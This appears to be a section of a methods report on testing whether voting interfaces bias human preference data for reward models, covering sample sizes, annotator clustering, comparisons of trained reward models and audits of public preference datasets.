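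Repeating some items within each version shows whether the interface changes the direction of people's preferences or just makes their answers less stable. If the longer answer wins 55% of votes in both versions, but people repeat their choice 80% of the time with the tall panel and 65% with the short one, the short panel adds noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other items between the two judgments and, if possible, collecting the judgments in separate sessions.

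### How many votes the test needs

The number of votes needed depends mainly on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power). These correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.842 below.

Some tests compare votes with a fixed value. If the software randomises the order of two answers, the top one should win exactly 50% of votes unless position matters. Detecting a true share of 55% takes

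((1.96 × 0.500 + 0.842 × 0.497) / 0.05)² ≈ 780 votes.

Here 0.500 and 0.497 are the standard deviations of a single vote when the true share is 50% and 55%, and 0.05 is the difference the test should detect.

Comparing two interfaces takes more votes because chance affects both results. If the longer answer wins 50% of votes with one panel and 55% with the other, the standard deviations become 0.7062 and 0.7053, and each interface needs

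((1.96 × 0.7062 + 0.842 × 0.7053) / 0.05)² ≈ 1,570 votes.

| Shift to detect | Votes against a fixed 50% | Votes for each of two interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 4,900 | 9,810 |
| 50% to 55% | 780 | 1,570 |
| 50% to 60% | 190 | 390 |

A bias as large as Copilot Arena's, where the completion shown on top won 86% of votes, would show up within a few dozen votes. Halving the size of the shift to be detected roughly quadruples the votes needed. A test with 1,570 votes per interface estimates the difference to within about 3.5 percentage points, so finding no significant effect doesn't prove that the interface didn't bias the votes.

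These figures assume that every vote comes from a different person. If everyone casts m votes and the correlation between two votes from the same person is c, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × c.

If each person casts 20 votes and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each interface needs about 3,050 votes, from roughly 150 people. By the same formula, ten people casting 50 votes each, as in some of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, provide about as much information as 145 independent votes. Having both groups judge the same pairs recovers some of the lost precision.

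A short panel may matter on phones but not on laptops, in which case an average over both would understate the problem on phones. But testing whether the shift differs by five points between two equally large groups takes about 6,300 votes per interface, four times as many as testing for a five-point shift overall. The team should therefore choose one or two comparisons in advance, based on how the interface could plausibly affect people, and treat any others as ideas for a later test.

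### From votes to reward models

A shift in votes doesn't necessarily change the trained model, but training can also amplify a small shift. To measure the effect, a developer can train one reward model on the votes from each interface, using the same base model, pairs, and number of votes, and then compare how the two models score responses that neither was trained on.

Kern and colleagues' tweet-labelling experiment is the closest precedent, because they also compared how models trained on each layout's labels classified the same test tweets. For offensive language, agreement among models from the four layouts with separate screens ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with models from the single-screen layout was only 0.68 to 0.75. Accuracy differed by just two or three points, so here too comparing predictions showed the layout's effect more clearly than comparing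 accuracy. The hate speech models showed no such divide.

Two reward models can also disagree because of chance in the training process or in the sample of votes. To measure this, the developer should split each interface's votes in half by annotator and train a model on each half. Suppose models from the same interface prefer different emails in 12% of pairs, and models from different interfaces do so in 20%. The interface then accounts for about 8 points of the disagreement. Without the same-interface comparison, the developer might attribute all 20 points to the interface.

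*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows why this baseline matters. It compared three ways of collecting human labels to improve a reward model. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses raised the model's benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and information about the task increased the gain to 1.1 points, and also letting annotators use search engines and advanced chatbots increased it to 3.2. In a preliminary check, however, the three sets of examples produced scores up to 0.6 points apart. The gap between the first two methods is about that size, so only the advantage of the full set of tools is clear, and the result can't show which tool helped.

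Next, the developer can have each reward model choose the best of, say, 16 responses to the same prompts, and check whether one model's choices are longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted. Where the two models choose different responses, people should judge the pair in a setting that doesn't closely resemble either interface, with plenty of time and both texts in full. A difference between the models shows that the interface mattered, but not which interface was better. To learn that, the developer needs evidence from outside the votes, such as whether the code ran or an expert found mistakes.

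### Auditing a finished dataset

Someone who receives a finished dataset can't randomise the interface that produced it. What they can check depends on which fields the developer kept.

| What the dataset contains | What an auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, both responses and the winner | Whether winners tend to be longer, more flattering or more formatted | Whether people wanted those features or the screen favoured them |
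| Position on the screen | Whether one position wins more often | Whether position matters, if someone shuffled the stored order |
| Annotator identifiers | How consistent people are, and whether a few people cast most of the votes | Whether consistent people share a bias |
| Dates and times | Whether preferences changed suddenly | What caused the change, without a record of redesigns |
| Responses without votes | Which prompts and models attract votes | What the people who didn't vote thought |

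The simplest check is to compare chosen and rejected responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for data used to train popular reward models, and links the models' biases to features that differ between the two groups. The researchers then added pairs in which a response with an exaggerated version of the feature was rejected. Further training on these pairs reduced the gap between the models' preferences and people's by 6.9% on average. This can be a sensible repair once an auditor knows that a feature is misleading, but the auditor can't learn that from the added pairs.

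Public datasets vary in what they keep. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that times are often available, annotator identifiers less reliably, and workload or time on task hardly ever. The compar:IA data are unusually complete. The release examined in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) has 641,277 rows, one for each turn of a conversation, but only about 208,000 reactions, so an auditor can study when people don't respond. The study used only the 137,293 French comparisons with a clear winner. In 19% of the votes with a winner, visitors had chosen which two models to compare. The site hid which was which until after the vote, but these visitors may have had favourites and tried to guess, so an auditor should check whether the results hold without their votes.

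An auditor should also confirm that the labels match the original ratings. Wu describes a scoring error in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by inspecting the data months after release. Correcting the error changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Reading a hundred random examples in full takes an afternoon and might catch an error that large.

Missing records make some checks impossible. An auditor can't estimate position bias without knowing the order in which responses appeared on the screen, and can't estimate feedback propensity without a record of non-responses. Without annotator identifiers, an auditor can't tell whether 10,000 votes came from 5,000 people or 50, so the margins of error will be too narrow by an unknown amount. If every vote came from one version of the interface, an auditor can't measure that version's effect because the data include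 no other version to compare it with.

The remaining option is to collect new votes on a random sample of the original pairs. The auditor can randomly assign each new annotator to a reconstruction of the old interface or to a version with the suspected fault removed. Comparing the new votes only with the old ones would be cheaper, but the annotators and the date would differ as well as the interface. If nobody knows what the old interface looked like, even a large disagreement between old and new votes won't show that the interface caused it.
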